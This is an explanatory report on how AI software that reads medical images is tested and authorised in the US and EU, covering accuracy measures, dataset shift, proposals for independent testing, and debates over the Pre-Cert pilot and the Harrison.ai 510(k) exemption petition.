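# Regulating AI That Reads Medical Images

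## How software that reads medical images is tested and authorised

Image-reading AI is software that uses machine learning to detect, measure, classify or describe findings on medical images, such as X-rays, mammograms, CT and MRI scans, and retinal photographs. Developers train a model on thousands of images that already carry a diagnosis, rather than writing rules for what a tumour looks like, and the model learns the pixel patterns that tend to go with disease. The earliest radiology product on the US regulator's list of AI devices is ImageChecker, which dates from 1998 and marked suspicious spots on mammograms, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

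The United States and the European Union both treat software that reads medical images as a medical device, under the same body of law as pacemakers and infusion pumps. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a maker may sell a device. In the EU, private organisations under government supervision certify most devices. Device law developed around physical products that behave the same way in every hospital and stay the same for years. Much of the argument about image-reading AI arises because it fits that description badly.

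### What the software does

The FDA sorts the software by what it does for the doctor. Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks areas of an image that look suspicious and leaves the radiologist to decide what the marks mean. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) characterises a finding, for example by scoring how likely a breast lesion is to be cancer. Many mammography products do both.

Computer-aided triage (CADt) software flags urgent scans so that they can be read sooner. If it detects signs of a bleed on a head CT, for example, it moves the scan towards the top of the reading list or sends an alert to a specialist's phone. A radiologist still reads every scan, flagged or not. If the software misses a bleed, that scan waits its usual turn, or somewhat longer if flagged scans have moved ahead of it.

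Other products take measurements, such as the volume of a heart chamber or the width of an artery. The newest kind drafts the written report. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the FDA had given "breakthrough" status to First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Breakthrough status gives a product priority in the FDA's review but does not authorise its sale. As of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

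Doctors make the final decision when using nearly all of these products. A well-known exception is LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reviewing the images.

### Measures of accuracy

Testers score the software against a reference standard, the best available evidence of the truth about each case. This may be a biopsy, a year of follow-up, or the majority view of a panel of experts. If the standard is a panel of radiologists looking at the same image and they all miss a cancer, the case counts as healthy and the software is marked wrong for finding the cancer.

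Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Most models produce a score, say from 0 to 100, and the maker picks the threshold above which the software flags a patient. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms, so a sensitivity figure means little without the specificity at the same threshold.

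The AUC, or area under the curve, does not depend on the choice of a single threshold. Testers plot sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold and measure the area under the resulting curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1.0 means that every diseased case scores higher than every healthy one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because the AUC measures only ranking, a product with an excellent AUC can still perform poorly in a clinic if its maker set the threshold too high or too low.

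None of these figures gives what a doctor with a flagged scan most wants to know, which is how likely the patient is to have the disease. That also depends on prevalence, the share of the tested patients who have it:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and run it on 1,000 patients in two different clinics.

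| | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 9 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 990 |
| False flags | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90 of 180 (50%) | 9 of 108 (about 8%) |

The software is identical in both columns, but half of its flags are correct in the clinic with 10% prevalence, compared with one in twelve in the clinic with 1% prevalence. Prevalence in screening programmes is similar to that in the right-hand column, since fewer than one in a hundred women who come for a routine mammogram have breast cancer.

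At 1% prevalence, a maker would need about 20,000 patients to get 200 cancers for a test set, so makers usually enrich the set with diseased cases. Enrichment alone does not change sensitivity, specificity or AUC, because these do not depend on prevalence. But the results do depend on which diseased cases are included, and a set full of large, obvious tumours will make the software look more accurate than it is.

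### Dataset shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build the software and the data it processes in use. The model learns from the mix of images and diagnoses in its training data to estimate P(Y given X), the probability of disease (Y, present or absent) for a patient with a particular image (X). That mix can change in three ways.

P(X) changes when the images change, for example when a hospital buys a CT scanner that produces sharper, grainier pictures than the old one. The patients and their diseases are the same, and a radiologist adapts within a day or so. But the model has to process patterns of pixels unlike any in its training data, and its scores for them may be little better than guesses.

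A change in P(Y) is a change in how common the disease is. Software developed at a cancer centre, where many patients have tumours, may be used at a screening clinic where few do. If images of diseased patients and images of healthy patients each look the same as before, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the share of flags that are correct falls, as in the table. Any probability the software shows next to a finding will also be too high.

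A change in P(Y given X) means that the same image now corresponds to a different diagnosis. For example, a larger tumour on a cancer patient's follow-up scan used to be a reliable sign that the cancer was growing. Since the arrival of immunotherapy, it occasionally means that the treatment is working, because immune cells enter the tumour and make it swell. A model trained before immunotherapy would wrongly classify such a scan as showing cancer growth.

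In practice, these changes tend to occur together, since moving from one hospital to another usually brings different scanners, patients and referral habits. The types of change also overlap mathematically because, by Bayes' rule, a change in how common a disease is alters the probability of disease given any particular image. Distinguishing between them is still useful because it points to what has to be fixed. A new threshold may be enough to correct for a change in prevalence, but it will not fix a model that cannot interpret the new scanner's images.

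### Authorisation in the United States

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes by risk, from class I (lowest) to class III (highest). The class depends mainly on the intended use, which is what the maker says the device is for. All makers must meet general controls, such as registering their devices and following good manufacturing practice. Most software that processes medical images is in class II, where makers must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for each type of device. For CADx software that assesses lesions suspicious for cancer, the maker must test whether the software improves doctors' readings and warn users of situations in which it may fail.

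Class II devices usually reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker names a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. This means that the new device has the same intended use, and either the same technology or differences that raise no new kind of question about safety and effectiveness. The maker does not usually have to run a new clinical trial. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days of review time, while the median AI device in 2025 took 142 days from submission to clearance, according to IntuitionLabs. Once on the market, the new device can serve as the predicate for the next one. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, object that this passes gaps in the evidence from one device to the next.

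A device with no predicate falls into class III by default, however low its risk. Through the De Novo route, the maker of a new type of device can ask the FDA to place it in class I or II instead. If the FDA agrees, it writes a regulation for the type, with special controls where they are needed. CADt began this way in 2018, when the FDA granted a De Novo request from Viz.ai for software that looks for a blocked large artery on CT scans of the brain's blood vessels and alerts a stroke specialist. Makers of later triage software could then file a 510(k) and cite an existing device as the predicate.

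Class III devices go through premarket approval. The maker has to supply clinical evidence, often from trials, that the device itself is safe and effective, which makes this the slowest and most expensive route to market. ImageChecker took this route in 1998. In January 2020 the FDA moved detection software for mammograms down to class II, so the maker of a similar product today can use a 510(k).

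Almost all the AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list were authorised through 510(k). Mesko counts 1,614 devices on the list in September 2026, of which 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, or 76%. An earlier count by Abulibdeh and colleagues, up to 5 December 2025, found 1,059 radiology devices among 1,357, or 78%. The later total is higher partly because the FDA has authorised more devices since then and partly because it keeps adding older decisions to the list. The pace is still rising, with 235 decisions from 2024, 335 from 2025 and 181 from the first half of 2026 on the September list.

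These numbers are a rough guide to how many devices use AI to read images. The FDA cautions on the list's web page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the list is not comprehensive, since staff compile it mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. The radiology figure includes software that only improves the picture or helps to plan treatment. It leaves out some products that do read images, such as those that spot polyps during a colonoscopy, because they fall under other specialties.

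### What a submission contains

An imaging submission first describes the model's inputs and outputs and how the maker built and trained it. It then describes the data. Here the FDA cares most about independence, which means that the test images should come from different patients than the training images, and preferably from different hospitals. This rule is easy to break by accident. If one X-ray of a patient is used for training and another for testing, the model has in effect been trained on part of the test. A subtler mistake is to take images from a single hospital and divide them at random. The two halves then share the same scanners, protocols and staff, so the result is weak evidence of how the software will perform elsewhere. Testing on images from sites that supplied no training data is called external validation.

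The standalone test measures the software by itself against the reference standard. It needs no doctors once the truth about each case is settled, so the maker can run it on many cases and break the results down by age, sex, race, scanner model or lesion size. Most of this breakdown appears in the product's labelling. It carries more weight in the authorisation decision when the maker claims a certain level of performance for a particular group.

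Where doctors have to interpret the output, the FDA generally also wants a reader study, in which a group of doctors reads the same cases with and without the software and the maker compares the readings. The statistical analysis treats both the doctors and the patients as samples, so that the results can apply to radiologists and patients outside the study. For CADt, which changes the order in which cases are read, makers have usually relied on a standalone test and a measurement of how quickly the alert goes out.

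Reader studies are mostly done under laboratory conditions. Doctors read old cases in which disease is far more common than in their daily work, and they often see the image without the patient's history or earlier scans. These conditions make it easier to isolate the effect of the software. But a gain in the study is better evidence that the software can help than of how much it will help in ordinary practice.

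### The FDA's 2025 draft guidance

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends what submissions for AI devices of every kind should contain. Its nonbinding recommendations cover the whole life of a product, from design to maintenance after sale. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the main sections are on device description, user interface and labelling, risk assessment, data management, model development, validation, performance monitoring, cybersecurity and a public summary.

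Much of this restates what imaging companies already submit, but the parts on disclosure and what happens after sale are more demanding. The FDA wants the labelling to disclose that the device uses AI, what data the maker developed it on, how well it performed, its known limitations and how the maker or user will monitor its performance. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the agency also recommends a "model card", a short standard summary of such facts, and supplies an example.

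Machine-learning engineers often use "validation" for the stage of development when they tune a model and choose between versions. But the FDA asks makers to use the word only as device law defines it, to mean objective evidence that the finished device meets the requirements of its intended use.

The guidance was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. The FDA listed finishing it, and producing a first draft on generative AI, among its top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The final version may have a different title, because the agency announced in November 2026 that it would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in all its official documents (RAPS, *FDA to refer to AI as 'super intelligence' going forward*).

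### The European route

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR) governs this software in the EU and sorts devices into four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A maker can certify most class I devices itself. For class IIa and above, it needs a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has designated to certify devices. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, diagnostic imaging software generally needs one.

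The notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines its technical documentation. If satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. The maker may then put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

The clinical evaluation is the central part of the documentation. In it, the maker gathers and assesses the clinical evidence for its device. For software, EU guidance divides the evaluation into three questions: whether what the software measures is related to the disease, whether it produces the right output from the images it receives, and whether that output helps with the patients it is meant for. The evidence can come from the maker's own studies, from published research or, under strict conditions, from an equivalent device. The maker must keep the evaluation up to date while the device is on sale. The AI Act, a general AI law, is due to add further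 duties for most of these devices from August 2028, under a political agreement of May 2026.

### Where image-reading AI strains device law

In both the United States and Europe, the decision to let a product onto the market depends largely on how one version of the software performed on one collection of images. Hospitals differ in their scanners and patients, and a model can be less accurate for some groups of patients even when its average accuracy is acceptable. Good results in the submission therefore do not establish that the software will work as well at a hospital that had no part in the test.

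Software that suits a hospital when it is installed may also become less accurate as the hospital replaces scanners, its mix of patients changes, and treatments alter what the images mean. This decline may go unnoticed for a long time because the software keeps producing marks and scores in the same form as before.

The obvious way to fix an outdated model is to retrain it on newer data, and makers would like to do so often. But a retrained model is in some respects a new product, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA, unless the agency has approved a plan for it in advance under *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Reviewing every update delays improvements that patients need, but allowing updates without review may let a worse model replace a better one.

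## The case for independent testing against a fixed definition of the task

On the routes to market described so far, the maker largely decides what its software looks for, gathers the test images and runs the test. In 2020 David Larson, Hugh Harvey, Daniel Rubin, Neville Irani, Justin Tse and Curtis Langlotz, most of them from radiology departments, argued in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* that the medical profession should instead define each diagnostic task, and that independent evaluators should score competing products on the same images.

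### Separating the task from the software

The six examined the frameworks of the FDA, the EU and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national regulators agree on common guidance. In all three they found confusion between a diagnostic task, such as deciding whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and the algorithm that performs it. Larson, Rubin and Langlotz (2021) explain why this matters in the policy brief *Improving AI Software for Healthcare Diagnostics*. Doctors have mostly performed these tasks without formal definitions, so each developer has to interpret the task for itself. Two products sold for "pneumonia" may therefore perform different tasks, and nobody can say which product is better. Makers then also have less reason to improve their products.

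Larson's example is the first months of COVID-19, when radiologists graded lung damage on scales from 0 to 4, 0 to 6 or 0 to 25. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *When AI Reads Medical Images* (2020), he called this inconsistency healthy at first, because doctors try out the scales, publish their results and eventually settle on a standard. But if developers build rival scales into proprietary software before that happens, they risk "hardwiring the chaos".

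The other complaints are about testing. Algorithms can behave unpredictably on images unlike those in the test, many hospitals lack the means to check for this, and makers have a commercial interest in a good result. *Building better diagnostic standards for medical AI*, published by Brookings and written by Larson, Rubin and Langlotz, refers to makers carefully curating, or even manipulating, the test data they show regulators, but it cites no specific case.

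### A definition of pneumonia

A task definition, as they propose it, has four parts:

- the medical background and the purpose of the task
- a description of the task, with the clinical criteria, any measurements and every permitted answer
- detailed instructions for labelling images
- illustrated examples and counterexamples

The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional society, publishes short, partial definitions of image-reading tasks. Its pneumonia entry gives the purpose as detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays of adults. It describes three typical patients: a 69-year-old with fever and a cough, a 55-year-old on a ventilator in intensive care, and a 42-year-old with a weakened immune system after a bone marrow transplant. The permitted answers are "pneumonia present", "pneumonia absent" and "unknown". The entry also lists the X-ray views the software may receive and other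 conditions the patient may have, such as heart failure, a tumour or scarring from an old illness.

Defining a case is harder. Pneumonia is an infection, and an X-ray shows only a pale patch where there should be dark, air-filled lung. The ACR warns that a partly collapsed lung base is very difficult to tell from pneumonia on the image alone, and that doctors also need facts such as the patient's temperature and white blood cell count. A definition could count only patients whose infection other tests have confirmed, or it could count every X-ray that a radiologist would call suspicious. Software built to the looser definition would score badly under the stricter one, since each collapsed lung base it flagged would be a false alarm. *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from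 the Radiological Society of North America with radiologists' labels for "possible pneumonia".

The ACR entry includes no labelling instructions. A full definition would have to specify whether the people labelling the images may see laboratory results, how many of them must read each image, and how to resolve disagreements. Its counterexamples might include a collapsed lung base and fluid from heart failure, each with the correct answer.

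The definition also needs a rule for scoring "unknown" answers. Suppose that 100 patients have pneumonia and the software answers "present" for 70, "absent" for 15 and "unknown" for 15. Its sensitivity is 70% if "unknown" counts as a miss, 85% if it counts as "present", and 82% if the tester leaves those patients out. Radiologists' reports can be uncertain too, and *The Clinical Utility of Chest Radiography for Identifying Pneumonia* (2019) recalculated the accuracy of chest X-rays using different ways of counting the uncertain ones.

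### Five steps and four phases

Evaluation then has five steps. The first is to identify the task, and the rest measure capability in controlled conditions, effectiveness in real clinics, performance at each hospital that installs the product (local validation), and durability over time. Larson and his co-authors want makers to build these steps into development as four phases, like those of a drug trial.

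| Phase | What the evaluator measures |
|---|---|
| I. Feasibility | Performance on a small test set under ideal conditions |
| II. Capability | Performance in a controlled setting that simulates real conditions |
| III. Effectiveness | Performance in real clinics, including local validation at each site |
| IV. Durability | Performance over time, including the effect of updates |

A third party would score the product on a reference test set. The maker would also submit a clinical evaluation report and a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for later updates.

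Testing in sequence allows each result to be compared with an earlier one. For example, software might have a sensitivity of 90% in the controlled test, 88% across the first few clinics and 70% at one hospital. The algorithm can evidently do the task, so the likely cause of the drop is something about that hospital, such as its scanners or its patients. With only its own figure of 70%, the hospital could not tell whether the software was poor in general or just unsuited to conditions there. Most imaging submissions to the FDA today rest on phase II-type evidence, from stored images and laboratory reader studies.

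*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, a 2026 review, found that none of the radiology frameworks it examined fully covered every stage from development to monitoring.

### Performance beyond accuracy

The 2020 paper lists 12 measures of performance, and several have little to do with how often the software is right. Transparency means users can find out what criteria the software applies and how well it has performed. Auditability means someone can later reconstruct what happened, for example which version of the software read a scan and what it reported.

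A fail-safe makes the software signal when it cannot do its job, as when an image is blurred. Without one, a pneumonia detector for adults may return a confident score for a child's X-ray. Larson told Stanford HAI that regulators did not require fail-safes. They do complicate testing, because a maker could improve its results by having the software decline every difficult image. An evaluator would need to report how often the software declines alongside its sensitivity and specificity.

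### Comparisons of products on the same images

The best evidence for the proposal comes from researchers who have since run competing products on shared data. Maiter and colleagues tested seven commercial products on chest X-rays from 5,235 adults referred by primary care doctors to a single UK centre. Hall (2026) reports in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* that sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%.

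Part of that spread could come from the thresholds the makers chose. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* reports that some of the products found more tumours than radiologists but also raised many more false alarms. Thresholds cannot explain all of it, though. If the products ranked patients the same way, a lenient product would flag everyone a strict one did, but these products often flagged different people.

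The study did not publish its results by product name, according to the imaging company RT Medical, so hospitals can learn from it that the choice of product matters, but not which one to buy.

Project AIR, led by Kicky van Leeuwen, names the products it tests. *Project AIR* describes its aim as helping hospitals choose products through standardised tests on images from several centres. According to *Lung nodule AI comparison*, a page by Oxipit, one of the companies tested, the team keeps the test images confidential so that it can repeat the test with new products and updates, and the makers had no control over the data. The first round tested seven products on detecting lung nodules in chest X-rays. MedImaging gives an average AUC of 0.81 for the human readers and higher figures for four of the products: 0.93 for Lunit, 0.90 for Annalise.ai, 0.88 for Oxipit and 0.86 for Milvue. Two other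 products estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays about as well as the human readers.

The team planned to test fracture detection next, and hoped that radiology departments would one day refuse to buy products whose makers don't take part in such comparisons. As long as taking part is voluntary, a maker that expects a poor result can decline. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* cites a review that found no scientific evidence on performance for two-thirds of CE-marked AI products, so buyers often have no published results to use instead.

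These projects provide independent testing but not a common definition of the task. Carey's *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* describes a comparison of nine products for detecting pneumothorax (air around the lung) on 394 X-rays. The group created its own reference labels by having two radiologists label each image and a third settle disagreements. Another group could label the same images differently and get a different ranking.

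### Objections

Cost is the obvious difficulty, because every task needs its own test set with enough diseased cases, and the sets go out of date as scanners change. But one set can serve every maker, and running software on stored images is far cheaper than a drug trial. The main delay would come from phase III, which takes time and needs working clinics. A maker that updates its product several times a year could not repeat that phase for each version, which is presumably why the proposal includes a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

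The evaluator also has to keep the test images secret, because a set that makers can train on is no longer a valid test. Even a secret set becomes less reliable if makers can submit software repeatedly. Suppose a set contains 200 cancers and a maker submits 20 versions of its software, each with a true sensitivity of 90%. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about two percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would be expected to score about 94%, and the maker could advertise a nonexistent gain. Similar versions make similar errors, so the inflation would be smaller in practice. The evaluator can limit it further by capping the number of attempts and replacing images regularly.

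Radiologists earn their living by reading images, so a society of radiologists might define tasks in ways that keep radiologists necessary. The policy brief asks for a body free of conflicts of interest and suggests only that medical societies "may be an optimal venue". It does not say how to protect the societies from pressure from their members. Patients and other specialists could sit on the panels, but someone would still have to choose them.

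The labels themselves may also be a poor guide. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed managers who were evaluating five AI tools. All five looked highly accurate when scored against experts' labels but did poorly in the organisation's own pilot studies. The researchers concluded that labels record what experts decide but leave out much of how they decide it. This is a strong objection to relying on a phase II score alone, but a much weaker one to the full proposal, because phase III exists to catch that kind of failure.

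The strongest objection in 2026 is that products increasingly do many things at once. Software that checks a chest X-ray for 50 conditions would need 50 definitions, and some of the diseases are too rare to fill a test set. Testing each condition separately also doesn't show how false alarms add up. If specificity is 99% for every condition and the errors are independent, about 40% of healthy patients will receive at least one false flag. Software that drafts a whole report needs a different kind of benchmark, because there is no short list of permitted answers to score. The proposal works best for products with one clear job, and many products on sale are still of this kind.

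### Assurance laboratories

The most ambitious attempt at independent testing in the US covered all kinds of health AI. In late 2023 leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit group of hospitals, technology companies and others, proposed a national network of "assurance labs" to vet products before hospitals used them. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of roughly 30 labs, according to *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* in Fierce Healthcare. Biden administration officials promoted the idea, but in October 2024 about 80 people from member organisations were still discussing who would pay for the testing and how the labs would disclose conflicts of interest.

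The plan collapsed early in 2025. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that hospitals cared more about monitoring software they already used than about testing it before purchase. One well-resourced hospital was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI still arranged one project close to the original idea, in which BeeKeeper AI tests heart failure algorithms on data from two medical schools inside a secure computing environment.

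Political opposition had been growing since 2024, when Republican members of Congress objected to the role of large technology companies in CHAI. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of health, and FDA commissioner Marty Makary argued in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* that established companies were using CHAI to hold back start-ups. They said the government "will not force taxpayers to fund assurance labs" that it cannot hold accountable. Microsoft and Amazon then left the coalition. Anderson denies that CHAI was ever a gatekeeper.

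O'Neill and Makary also asked why a government would leave regulation to companies that profit from it. Larson and his co-authors start from much the same concern about makers that test their own products. The objection is strong against a lab run by the industry's largest firms but weaker against one that answers to the public. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has piloted a version of the publicly accountable kind with the nonprofit MITRE, though NIH describes the pilot as being for AI in research. The American Heart Association is working on a lab for AI that predicts cardiovascular disease.

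The health sector still wants help evaluating AI tools now that the plan has ended, and has asked the US health department for it (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). By December 2026, Anderson was discussing state "sandboxes", or supervised trials, as a source of the missing evidence in an interview with Hughes (2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a month earlier he had asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and said that nobody knew. An accuracy threshold would mean very little for a rare disease, because if 1% of patients have it, software that clears every patient is 99% accurate.

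## The case for less review before sale and more monitoring after it

Independent testing would add a step before a product goes on sale. Some makers, and at times the FDA itself, have instead wanted less review before sale. They argue that when a company has already taken one product through review, reviewing its next similar product adds too little protection to justify the expense and delay. They would let the company start selling the new product at once, provided that it closely monitors how the product performs in use.

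### Certifying the maker: the Pre-Cert pilot

In July 2017 the FDA launched its own version of this idea, the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, with nine companies. FDA staff would first appraise how well a company developed and maintained its software, and a company that passed would get a shorter review of each product. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency's final account, lists nine categories of indicator that staff found useful, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (when a company has to withdraw an update).

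Parts of a 510(k) submission, such as how the company tests code and controls versions, are much the same for each of its products, so it makes sense to review them once per company. But how well the software finds a bleed on a head CT is specific to each product. The FDA concluded that appraising the company could not replace product-by-product review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, the group that includes most image-reading AI. That leaves open whether it could do so for some of them.

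The pilot also ran into legal limits. In 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to the FDA that it was exceeding its powers, according to Citeline's *Digital Health Precertification*. The agency responded by tying the pilot to the De Novo route, which left it with few products to work on. Under that route, any special controls written for a pilot product would also apply to every later equivalent, including those from companies that nobody had appraised. The FDA also could not make participants hand over information that the law did not already require. In September 2022 it ended the pilot, saying that the approach was not practical under its existing powers and that a new one would need legislation. The pilot is weak evidence on whether certifying makers would work, because the FDA never got to try it on a broad range of products.

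### The 2021 attempt to exempt devices

In January 2021, days before the first Trump administration left office, the US health department made a much blunter proposal to exempt 83 types of class II device from 510(k) review altogether, with no appraisal of the maker and no new monitoring. The list included fluoroscopy systems and software that detects lung nodules on CT, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

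The department's only evidence was a count of reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events. The list also included a home ventilator, but the count was especially poor evidence for image-reading AI, because a scan looks normal at the time if both the software and the doctor miss a tumour, and nobody files a report about a normal scan. The new administration withdrew the plan in April 2021. Its notice, the Federal Register's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID–19 Public Health Emergency* (2021), found no sign that the department had consulted the FDA or even told it.

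### The Harrison.ai petition

Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes software for reading chest X-rays and head CTs, filed a more careful request in October 2025 through the consultancy Rubrum Advising (docket FDA-2025-P-5560).

The petition relied on section 510(m)(2) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section anyone may ask the FDA to exempt a type of class II device from 510(k), and the agency may agree if it determines that a 510(k) is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. The FDA must publish the petition and take comments for 60 days. If it does not respond within 180 days of receiving a petition, the law treats the petition as granted. The FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2025) sets out four factors that it generally considers:

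- whether the device type has a significant history of false claims or inherent risks
- whether the characteristics that make it safe and effective are well established
- whether users can readily detect a harmful change before it does harm, or else the change would not materially increase the risk of injury or misdiagnosis
- whether changes are unlikely to move the device into a different class

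Harrison.ai asked for a partial exemption covering four device types. A maker would qualify if it already held one relevant clearance.

| Device type | FDA product codes | Earlier clearance needed |
|---|---|---|
| CADx for lesions suspicious for cancer | POK | One for CADx, CADe or combined CADe/x |
| CADe ("medical image analyzer") | MYN | One for CADx, CADe or combined CADe/x |
| Combined detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | QBS, QDQ | One for CADx, CADe or combined CADe/x |
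| CADt | QAS, QFM | One for CADt |

So a company with one clearance for marking lung nodules on X-rays could then have sold software that scores breast lesions on MRI. The four types account for about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's AI list, according to the announcement *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*.

In exchange, makers would accept new special controls. They would have to carry out a monitoring plan for each product after sale, let sites export the software's results, and build the instructions for use into the software. They could supply only sites that ran a training programme for the product, and the main users would have to be people qualified to read the images without the software. All existing duties would continue, including quality systems, adverse event reports and the special controls already in force. Makers would still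 have to test each product before selling it, but the FDA would not check the results first.

Harrison.ai also wanted more freedom in how to test. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes the company's suggestion that makers might validate many findings in a single study, which is closer to how a radiologist reads a scan.

### The gap between the United States and Europe

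The company mainly argued that American patients get less AI than patients elsewhere. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports that the petition reproduced a chart by the radiologist Keith Dreyer comparing the findings that AI can detect in the US with those available in Britain, the EU and Asia. The petition also said that makers often limit the US versions of their products to a few narrow tasks. Three other companies, AZmed, Radiobotics and Quibim, sent the FDA similar comparisons of their own products, according to the consultancy Innolitics (2026).

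Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* describes comprehensive systems that evaluate more than 100 findings at once, but the company's nine US clearances cover 13 indications on chest X-rays and head CTs. It won the first clearance in 2022, and at that rate it would need about 30 years to reach 100 indications.

The gap very likely exists, though much of the evidence comes from companies that would gain from closing it. How much it harms patients is much less clear. The number of findings a product can detect doesn't show how accurately it detects them, and many CE-marked products have no published evidence of accuracy. Checking for more findings also produces more false alarms, since the errors for each condition add up.

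The company also points out that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the US. But the FDA has already authorised more than 1,000 radiology devices, so hospitals may be making little use of AI for reasons other than review before sale, such as the cost of running it.

510(k) also does not rule out products that cover many findings. In September 2026 the FDA cleared triage software for 10 findings on abdominal CT, including appendicitis (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*). Two months later it cleared a related product for nine findings (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*). Makers of triage products have usually not needed a reader study, so these clearances are a poor guide to how hard it is to clear detection software with the same range. DeepHealth's chest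 X-ray product, a CADe device that the FDA also cleared in September 2026, is a closer comparison (Imaging Technology News, 2026, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*). It is built on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks.

### The comments

The FDA received more than 45 comments on the petition, and most opposed it. The 20 comments that Innolitics sorted were more evenly split, with six supporting the petition, eight supporting it with conditions and six opposing it.

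Support for the petition came mainly from makers. Lunit wrote that repeating the 510(k) process for every small update or new type of lesion brings experienced companies "diminishing returns for safety". It also liked that the proposal would keep out "unproven manufacturers". This would benefit Lunit, since start-ups would still have to file a 510(k) while their established rivals skipped it. Quibim agreed with the petition as long as the FDA made transparency and user training mandatory. But RevealDx, a maker that had won a clearance that month, urged the FDA to reject the petition entirely because monitoring after sale was not yet well established. The Coalition for Health AI and the Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging also opposed it.

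The Radiological Society of North America (2026) accepted that device law fits AI badly but called the exemption "inadequate and potentially harmful". Its main worry was that a missed finding is not obvious in the way a broken scanner usually is. It also argued that "one successful product from a vendor does not guarantee another one", because mammograms, CT and MRI scans rest on different physics and have different artefacts. It wanted the FDA to make change plans mandatory and to let both hospitals and manufacturers report drops in performance directly to the agency.

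The American College of Radiology (2026) neither endorsed the petition nor asked the FDA to refuse it. It passed on its members' concerns and made ten recommendations in case the FDA granted it. One concern was that the work of checking the software would move from the FDA to hospitals, which receive no dedicated payment for it. A large teaching hospital might manage this, but a small practice would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. Members also foresaw "strategic" submissions, in which a company gets a simple product cleared only so that a harder one qualifies for the exemption.

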